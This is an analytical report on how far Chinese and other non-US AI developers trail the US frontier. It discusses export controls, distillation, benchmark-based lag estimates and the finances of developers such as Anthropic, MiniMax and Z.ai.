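# Catch-up by non-US frontier AI developers and the factors governing it

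## Who is behind, and what catching up means

The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies in the United States. Developers in China, Europe and elsewhere build similar models, and their best ones reach the same level of ability some months later. Could a developer outside the United States close that gap? And do American export controls, which limit what US companies may sell or provide abroad, make it harder or easier to close?

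US controls can make it harder for foreign developers to catch up by keeping advanced chips from them, but they could also help those developers by sending them customers. Suppose the US government bars a foreign bank from using an American model, and the bank turns to a Chinese one. The American developer loses revenue and the Chinese developer gains some of it. With enough such customers, the Chinese developer could pay for the training it needs to catch up. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, makes the first part of this argument, that blocking legitimate customers abroad sends their demand to competitors. Whether this would help those competitors catch up depends on how much revenue they gain and what it can buy.

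The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date. Most published comparisons use the public frontier, because outsiders can mostly test only models that are available to the public. A developer outside the United States has reached parity when its best model matches the frontier at the same date across a broad range of tasks. The lag is the number of months between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the lag for Chinese models has averaged about seven months since 2023.

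### The developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between three companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also train models.

China's list is longer and changes more often. The six developers mentioned most often are also the six that Epoch AI picked for a study of Chinese job advertisements. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began as a hedge fund's side project and became famous in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models rivalled American ones despite weaker chips. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and the company has no conventional business model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up under Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models.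 Its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, came close to the frontier at least six months before many observers had thought a Chinese model could, according to Gordon (2026), *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

Z.ai, also in Beijing, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models. MiniMax, which makes language models and the Hailuo video models, listed in Hong Kong the same month. The remaining two, Alibaba and ByteDance, are very large companies with other businesses that can pay for their AI. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which many developers abroad build on. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao language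 models and Seedance, which Gul ranks among the most capable video generators.

New developers keep entering the field, some from unexpected industries. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a large model that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Mistral AI, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as a company with relatively little computing power that has nonetheless hired researchers from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country, so most of the evidence about catching up is about China.

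### Compute, open weights and distillation

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running AI models. It comes from specialised chips, most famously Nvidia's, which developers own or rent in data centres. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers over weeks or months until the model does well at producing text, code or images. Before the long final training run, a developer makes many smaller runs to see which ideas work, generates training data with models it already has, and trains some models that it never releases. Serving users also takes compute, because every answer requires new calculation.

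Serving customers and developing new models can use the same chips, so a developer that gives more of them to customers earns more now but has less left for its next model. Research compute is the part used for experiments and training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai divided it. At all three, final training runs took well under a third of spending on research compute, and the rest went to other work, much of it exploratory.

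A follower that learns secondhand what worked for the leader should be able to skip much of the search and build a similar model for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that skips experiments, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. A follower also still needs enough compute for the final run. When MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*.

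Followers also differ from leaders in how they release their models. Most top American models are closed, meaning that customers use them by subscription or through a programming interface and the developer keeps the parameters. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of Congress, says that open models spread quickly because programmers can adapt them and run them cheaply, while closed models bring in far more direct revenue. A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity but usually pays the developer nothing, so a foreign customer can leave an American developer for a Chinese model without much money reaching China. However, as of April 2026, Alibaba released most of its models openly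 but kept its best ones closed.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers put questions to the stronger model in bulk, record its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense of the word, the model being trained learns from the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible output as well as from its final output. A rival who queries a closed model generally gets only the final text, and the looser sense has become the common one. Distillation is widespread and legal in itself. As The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out, it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. But it can pass on selected skills at low cost.

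### Chip controls and model controls

Chip controls are export controls on AI chips and on the equipment and memory used to make them. They began in October 2022, when the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The controls were based partly on scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs yield more capable models. If the pattern held, a country without the best chips would struggle to build the best AI (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*).

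Model controls are government limits on foreign access to an AI model itself. They began in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

The June order departed from the Commerce Department's earlier legal position by treating access to a model as an export. A foreign subscriber to an American model receives answers over the internet, while the model stays on the developer's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had held that such remote use of software, with no transfer of code or technology, is not an export. A January 2025 rule did cover model weights, which are files that can be copied, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls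 to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the order's treatment of access as new and notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access.

The economic difference between chip controls and model controls matters more for catch-up than the legal one. Chip controls deprive the follower of an input, and chipmakers such as Nvidia lose the sales, while model controls take customers away from the leader. Diverted revenue is therefore mainly a concern with model controls. How serious it is depends on the diversion share, the fraction of US developers' lost revenue that goes to developers elsewhere. That share could be small, because a customer who loses Fable 5 can use an older Claude model or switch to OpenAI, unless Washington restricts those too. It could also be large among customers who conclude that no American supplier is safe to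 rely on.

Z.ai hoped for the second. It released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and advertised it as free of such restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, interpret the timing as a response to American policy. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have started training the model before the order, because training takes much longer than a day.

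The case that chip controls hinder followers is fairly good. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that the controls have given the United States time wherever the government has enforced them, and that other buyers, usually American, take the chips China cannot get. Chan agrees about the near term but expects a downside later, because the controls also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial has failed outright, because the gap narrowed over three years of tightening controls. I do not think that follows, because the gap might have narrowed more without controls, and nobody has observed how large it would have been.

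Model controls are harder to defend on these grounds, because the companies whose lead they are supposed to protect bear the cost. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, liken export controls to a tax on American technology firms and cite economic evidence that firms invest more in research when they can sell to a larger market. Model controls can also help protect that lead, however, because a developer that cannot query the best American models cannot distil them.

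### Matching, holding and overtaking

People who disagree about whether China is catching up often mean different things by "catching up". It might mean matching today's frontier once, staying level with it as it moves, or overtaking it.

Kimi K3 shows how far apart the first two are. It came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about five weeks after Fable 5, and its published test scores, taken at face value, put it level with both. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, argues against taking those scores at face value. Some months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on a widely used index, but it ranked well below Claude Fable 5.2 and behind OpenAI, Google and Meta. The index had changed its tests in the meantime,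 which accounts for some of the drop, but Moonshot had still lost whatever parity it reached in July.

Holding is harder because even a follower that learns every one of the leader's methods on the day a new model comes out must still train its own. If that takes three months, the figure Epoch AI uses for illustration, the leader has made three more months of progress by the time the copy is ready. A pure copier therefore has a minimum lag equal to the time it needs to work out what the leader did plus the time it needs to train. More money can shorten both but cannot eliminate them. Release dates may also understate the lag, since a leader can finish a model well before announcing it or give it only to selected customers.

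Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer short of compute to make up ground: invent better methods and improve data faster than the leaders, replicate the leaders' innovations, or train on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Only the first can put a follower ahead, though the other two can bring it close enough that one good idea of its own would do so. Epoch AI doubts that followers will out-invent leaders, because experiments need compute and because the big advances so far, including reasoning models, came mostly from companies with plenty of it. The counterargument is that a shortage of compute makes developers try risky, compute-saving ideas that a better-supplied company would pass over, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones.

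The distinction matters for the argument about diverted revenue. A windfall might pay for a developer to match the leaders once, but holding parity requires money on that scale every year, and more each year if the leaders keep raising their spending.

### Whose lag, and what money buys

A lag can be measured for a developer or for a country. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it compared the most capable public American models over time with the most capable public Chinese ones, regardless of who made them. This gives the country's lag, which at any date is the lag of its closest developer. That developer keeps changing. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in November 2025, when CAISI noted the growing number of Chinese companies near the top. Z.ai drew the most attention in June 2026, and Moonshot regained it in July. China's lag can therefore stay steady while each of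 its companies is further behind than that most of the time.

Gul suggests that China's answer to OpenAI may be many companies, each ahead in something different. That would not be parity, since none of their models would match the frontier in every area. Customers might not care, as they can pick a different model for each job. But splitting revenue among a dozen companies is a poor way to fund training, because each can afford only a modest run and many of the runs repeat the same experiments.

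Equal spending does not bring equal capability. A dollar buys less compute for a developer that cannot purchase the best chips, while good methods and distillation get more capability from the same compute. The heaviest spender does not always have the best model. Epoch AI, for example, thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Developers may also have different goals. Chan describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and robots than in reaching the frontier first, and some of the money goes to those uses.

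National resources are an even less reliable guide to AI capability than spending. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that observers mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. China, for example, generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it doesn't have enough advanced chips and memory to turn the extra power into compute.

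Catch-up depends on revenue, capital, chips, researchers, methods and data. Developers use revenue and outside capital (investment, debt, a parent company's profits or state funds) to buy chips, within the limits of what factories can make and governments allow. Researchers, methods and data determine how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Capability is roughly the amount of compute multiplied by how well it is used, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must use it ten times as well to draw level. New revenue does little for a developer that cannot buy chips with it.

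## How far behind the non-US models are

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from just over one month to ten months. Several concern the same few models, so most of the spread comes from how people measure the lag.

### How to compute a lag

A model's lag is the time between the date the frontier first reached its score and the date of its own release. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The first public American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release.

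The estimated lag depends on what counts as a tie. Kimi K2.6 scored only two points less than Gemini 3 Pro, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than that. If models within three points of each other count as equal, Kimi K2.6 had also caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro from December, and the first clearly better model was Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 February. The same data then give a lag of about two and a half months, half the first figure.

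Both figures are backward-looking lags, meaning the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. scaling01 contrasts this with the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which can only be forecast. Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking.

A plain average of test scores would be a poor basis for any of this, because old tests become too easy and few models take all the same ones. The ECI gets around both problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

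score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software then fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model needs results on only some of the benchmarks to get a place on the scale. However, new results change the points of models already on the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025 and 146.5 in May 2026, though the model was the same.

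A gap in points and a gap in months can move in opposite directions, because they are related roughly like this:

gap in points ≈ lag in months × points the frontier gains per month

A developer can get closer to the frontier in months but fall further behind in ability if the frontier starts advancing faster. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026, writing that China was fewer months behind than before but "the months are denser now". For example, if the frontier gains one point a month on a capability scale, a developer six months behind is six points behind. If the frontier then gains two points a month and the lag shrinks to four months, the gap grows to eight points.

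Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best public American model when it was released. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days. For diverted revenue, the gap in points arguably matters more than the lag, because customers choose between the models currently on sale.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last day on which the best American model was at most one ECI point better. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, so they exclude the models that renewed the debate in 2026.

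Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models is newer and lower. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and eight points. The four-month lag is not directly comparable with the earlier seven-month one, because the newer estimate uses a more generous rule for ties. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

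The two comparisons also cover different models. Some open-weight models are American, including Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and some Chinese models are closed. The open-weight lag is still a fair stand-in for China's lag since mid-2024, though not for 2023. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks by the team behind one of them, WeirdML, found nearly the same lag for Chinese open-weight models alone as for all open-weight models back to July 2024. Before that, the lag for Chinese models alone was notably larger. Including closed Chinese models would not have changed the result in April 2026 either, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

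*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka used one fixed version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. The lag then grew to 93 days only because time passed, as every follower's lag does between releases.

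Researchers estimate the lag in computer security separately, because governments worry about open-weight models that can hack. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were comparable to closed models from four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry used a security version of the ECI and put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An April study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had estimated the lag at 5.7 months (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

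Two further estimates rest on longer tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models for the research firm SemiAnalysis on coding, web research and other tasks in which models carry out many steps on their own. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of task that models complete half the time and estimated a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy. DeepSeek, in its V4 report, put the gap at three to six months.

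| Source | Models compared | Measure | Date of data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a strict test) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro against closed models | Hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 against closed models | Agentic tasks | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
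| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Open-weight and closed | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry and Lee | GLM-5.3 against closed models | Security version of ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo against closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

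### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is a good test case because many people measured it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, six on SemiAnalysis's agentic tasks, and almost seven on AISI's long simulated attacks. These estimates for a single model differ by a factor of two, even though the tests took place within about two months.

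Part of the explanation is that some tests are public. Developers can find the questions online and train models on tasks that closely resemble them, and the questions may also end up in training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions the testers don't release. For each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each of a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

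The lag measured on private benchmarks is probably somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the study counts as private. The scoring rule can also raise the average lag. When an open model jumps several levels at once, the average includes the longer delays for the lower levels, so it can exceed the model's distance from the frontier on its release day. But the same rule applies to the public benchmarks, so it cannot explain why the private lag is nearly twice as long. The more likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public benchmarks, and distillation may also contribute.

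Private benchmarks may still overstate how good the trailing developers' models are, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into benchmarks. The big American developers have more business customers, so they get more feedback from ordinary work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own selection of tests, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to better products around the model, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

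The gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. One of its long exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this exercise, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats its long exercises as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

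Averages over many tests can hide differences between subjects. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects expects open models to stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. Doubleword's blog post *Prediction* reports that the average lag over 18 Artificial Analysis measures stayed flat at just under five months, while the coding lag fell from fifteen months to one or two and most of the other lags grew moderately. An index weighted heavily toward coding will therefore show the trailing models catching up. In July 2026, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count.

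All these estimates leave out models that American developers have finished but not released. The true lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. The correction can be as large as the measured lag, but it does not explain why some measured lags have shrunk, since the delay was longer for GPT-4.

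### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and the largest open-weight model so far. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first in a public web design contest, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

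The benchmarks Moonshot selected suited K3. As scaling01 points out, they included no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and hardly any difficult mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. In coding, K3 came close to the best American models but did not match them.

The lag for K3 again varies with the measure. scaling01 calculated 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the index that Raschka used, the lag was 95 days when Moonshot published the weights. scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. thezvi guessed six months, with a minimum of four. The ECI figure deserves the most weight because it covers more subjects and adjusts for the difficulty of each test, though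 it was based on a handful of benchmarks.

On that figure K3 hardly shortened the lag, since Kimi K2.6 had been five months behind in April. But the gap in ECI points narrowed, from 7.8 between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro to about 4.5 between K3 and Fable 5, which scored 160. For customers, K3 was a much better substitute for the best American models than its predecessor.

K3 needed a lot of computing to reach its published scores. Moonshot got them all at the model's highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. K3 is also too large for most people who download it. Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 AI chips, and the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of Mozilla's chart. A company that wants to run a model on its own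 machines therefore faces a longer lag than the one in the headline figures.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November. The best evidence on it is Raschka's index, where it scored 337 on 3 December, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Has the lag shrunk since DeepSeek R1?

How much the lag has shrunk since January 2025 depends on how close DeepSeek R1 came to US models at that time. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. On several benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, R1 matched o1-preview 4.3 months later. On SemiAnalysis's tests, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The lag has roughly halved since then if the starting point is 8.5 months, but has changed little if it is 4.3 months.

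Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models took half as long in each era as in the one before to match its first closed model. Three eras make a short trend, and the result for the last one depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, compared with 4.8 months for Opus 4.5.

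The ECI data suggest that the lag grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026. At the end of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was more than eight months. This estimate is fragile because DeepSeek-V3.2 is within one point of o3 in the scores that Epoch AI recalculated in May 2026. Under the same rule, the lag could be measured from as late as August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared, which would make it less than five months. The lag was five months by April 2026, and about the same or slightly less after K3.

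Other measures differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around R1 and grew afterwards, but its data end before Kimi K3. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months from 2023 to October 2025, slightly below its figure for early 2026. AISI found that the lag had shrunk in hacking, where open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Raschka's index shows the clearest decline, with lags at release of 130 days for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

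The lag on broad measures was about the same in mid-2026 as when R1 came out, though it was probably longer in between. The lag in coding and agentic work has shrunk. Nobody has yet published an ECI score for K3.1 Pro, which would show whether the broad lag has started to shrink too.

Interconnects calls Moonshot's K3 the closest open models have come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek was unusually quick to adopt reasoning, then a new method, while Moonshot mostly scaled up methods already known to work, with a bigger model and better data. Moonshot's approach needs a lot of compute, and thezvi expected it to be a while before the company could take another such step. Less than four months later, K3.1 Pro was even closer to the frontier, at least on Raschka's index.

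## How revenue turns into training spending

A customer who moves from an American developer to a Chinese one helps China catch up only if the money ends up paying for research compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the usual route as a feedback loop: better models attract customers, and their revenue, along with the investment it attracts, pays for the compute used to make better models. Some of the money goes to other expenses, including serving customers, which in 2026 took a far larger share of revenue at two Chinese developers than at Anthropic.

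### Around the loop

Better models clearly brought in customers in 2026. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, coding agents (models that write and test software largely on their own) became good enough for much paid work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Growth also slows when a developer's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

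Revenue translates into compute less directly, because developers order compute long before the revenue arrives. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as demand exceeded what the company had planned for. It has since committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*), nearly all for compute. To recoup that, it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. So a developer's compute this year depends largely on what it and its investors expected a year or more ago.

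A developer that profits from every customer may still need investors' money to grow. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives the arithmetic. A developer with a gross margin of 50% spends half its revenue on serving customers and can spend the other half on research, so its revenue covers all its compute, split equally between the two. Suppose it will need three times as much compute next year, again split equally, and wants to put as much into research now as it will use for customers then. That research would take 1.5 times its current total compute. Serving today's customers takes another 0.5 times, so the developer must pay for twice the compute that its revenue covers.

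OpenAI was in roughly that position in the third quarter of 2026, when it lost $10.9 billion on about $10 billion of revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 costs of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock exchange filings for MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute made up more than half of each developer's costs.

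| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% of expenses | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Expenses divided by revenue | 2.2 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

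Anthropic's expenses were two to three times its revenue, while MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai almost twelve times, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* gives a range of two to three times for all three companies, which is right only for Anthropic. OpenAI also fits that range, with reported 2025 costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

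Anthropic has since come close to breaking even. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute (CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*). The Chinese companies are still far from breaking even. MiniMax's expenses in the first half of the year were about 3.9 times its revenue (MiniMax, 2026). In the same six months, Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development alone, with revenue of 954 million yuan (The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). Both still pay for most of their training with investors' money.

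The cost of serving customers can take up most of a developer's revenue. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned and spent between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion. Running the models cost $4 billion, and 40 to 50% of that went to serving free users. Staff outside research cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and legal and office costs were $0.2 billion. That left almost nothing, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement. In the four months before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development, more than twice the roughly $2 billion in revenue left after the cost of running GPT-5 and its other models from August to December.

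By Tom's Hardware's calculation, Anthropic had 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after serving costs in the first half of 2026, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the fees of companies that resell its models. A year earlier the figures were 12 cents and 2 cents. Z.ai had about 26 cents left after serving costs and MiniMax about 18, according to Huxiu's *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026).

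If new customers are as profitable as existing ones, a dollar of revenue that moves from Anthropic to MiniMax costs Anthropic 85 cents that it could have spent on research and gives MiniMax only 18 cents. Chinese margins could improve, though. Z.ai says its margin fell from 50% because it is moving quickly into cloud services, which are still at an early stage. Customers who have lost their American supplier might also accept higher prices.

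Price cuts also reduce the revenue that developers can spend on training. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut more, and in China, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are cutting theirs. When a developer lowers its prices to keep a customer, the customer keeps the difference, so Chinese competition can reduce American developers' revenue without that money going to any Chinese developer.

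AI companies pay much of their wages in shares, so wages reduce the cash available for compute by less than the expense shown in their accounts. OpenAI awarded its staff about $6 billion in stock in 2025. Stock awards count as an expense and dilute other shareholders, but they don't use cash.

### Why experiments cost more than the final run

Research compute was the largest single cost that Epoch AI could identify at all three companies. Final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate, and over slightly later periods 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. They worked out the cost of each run from the number of calculations it took:

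cost = calculations / (chip's peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. On chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 calculations per second, run at 25% utilisation (the fraction of peak speed reached in practice) and cost $2 an hour, that would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million. Z.ai, a company of roughly DeepSeek's standing, spent $216 million on research compute in a year.

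Most of the difference is the cost of finding out what to train. Researchers have to try each promising idea at several sizes, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. They experiment first because a mistake in the final run would waste months, as Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in an interview cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

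Experiments also waste chips. Jobs crash or wait in a queue, and chips sit idle while someone looks for a bug. A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share could be as low as 12%, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that MiniMax skips experiments.

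### A formula for spending parity

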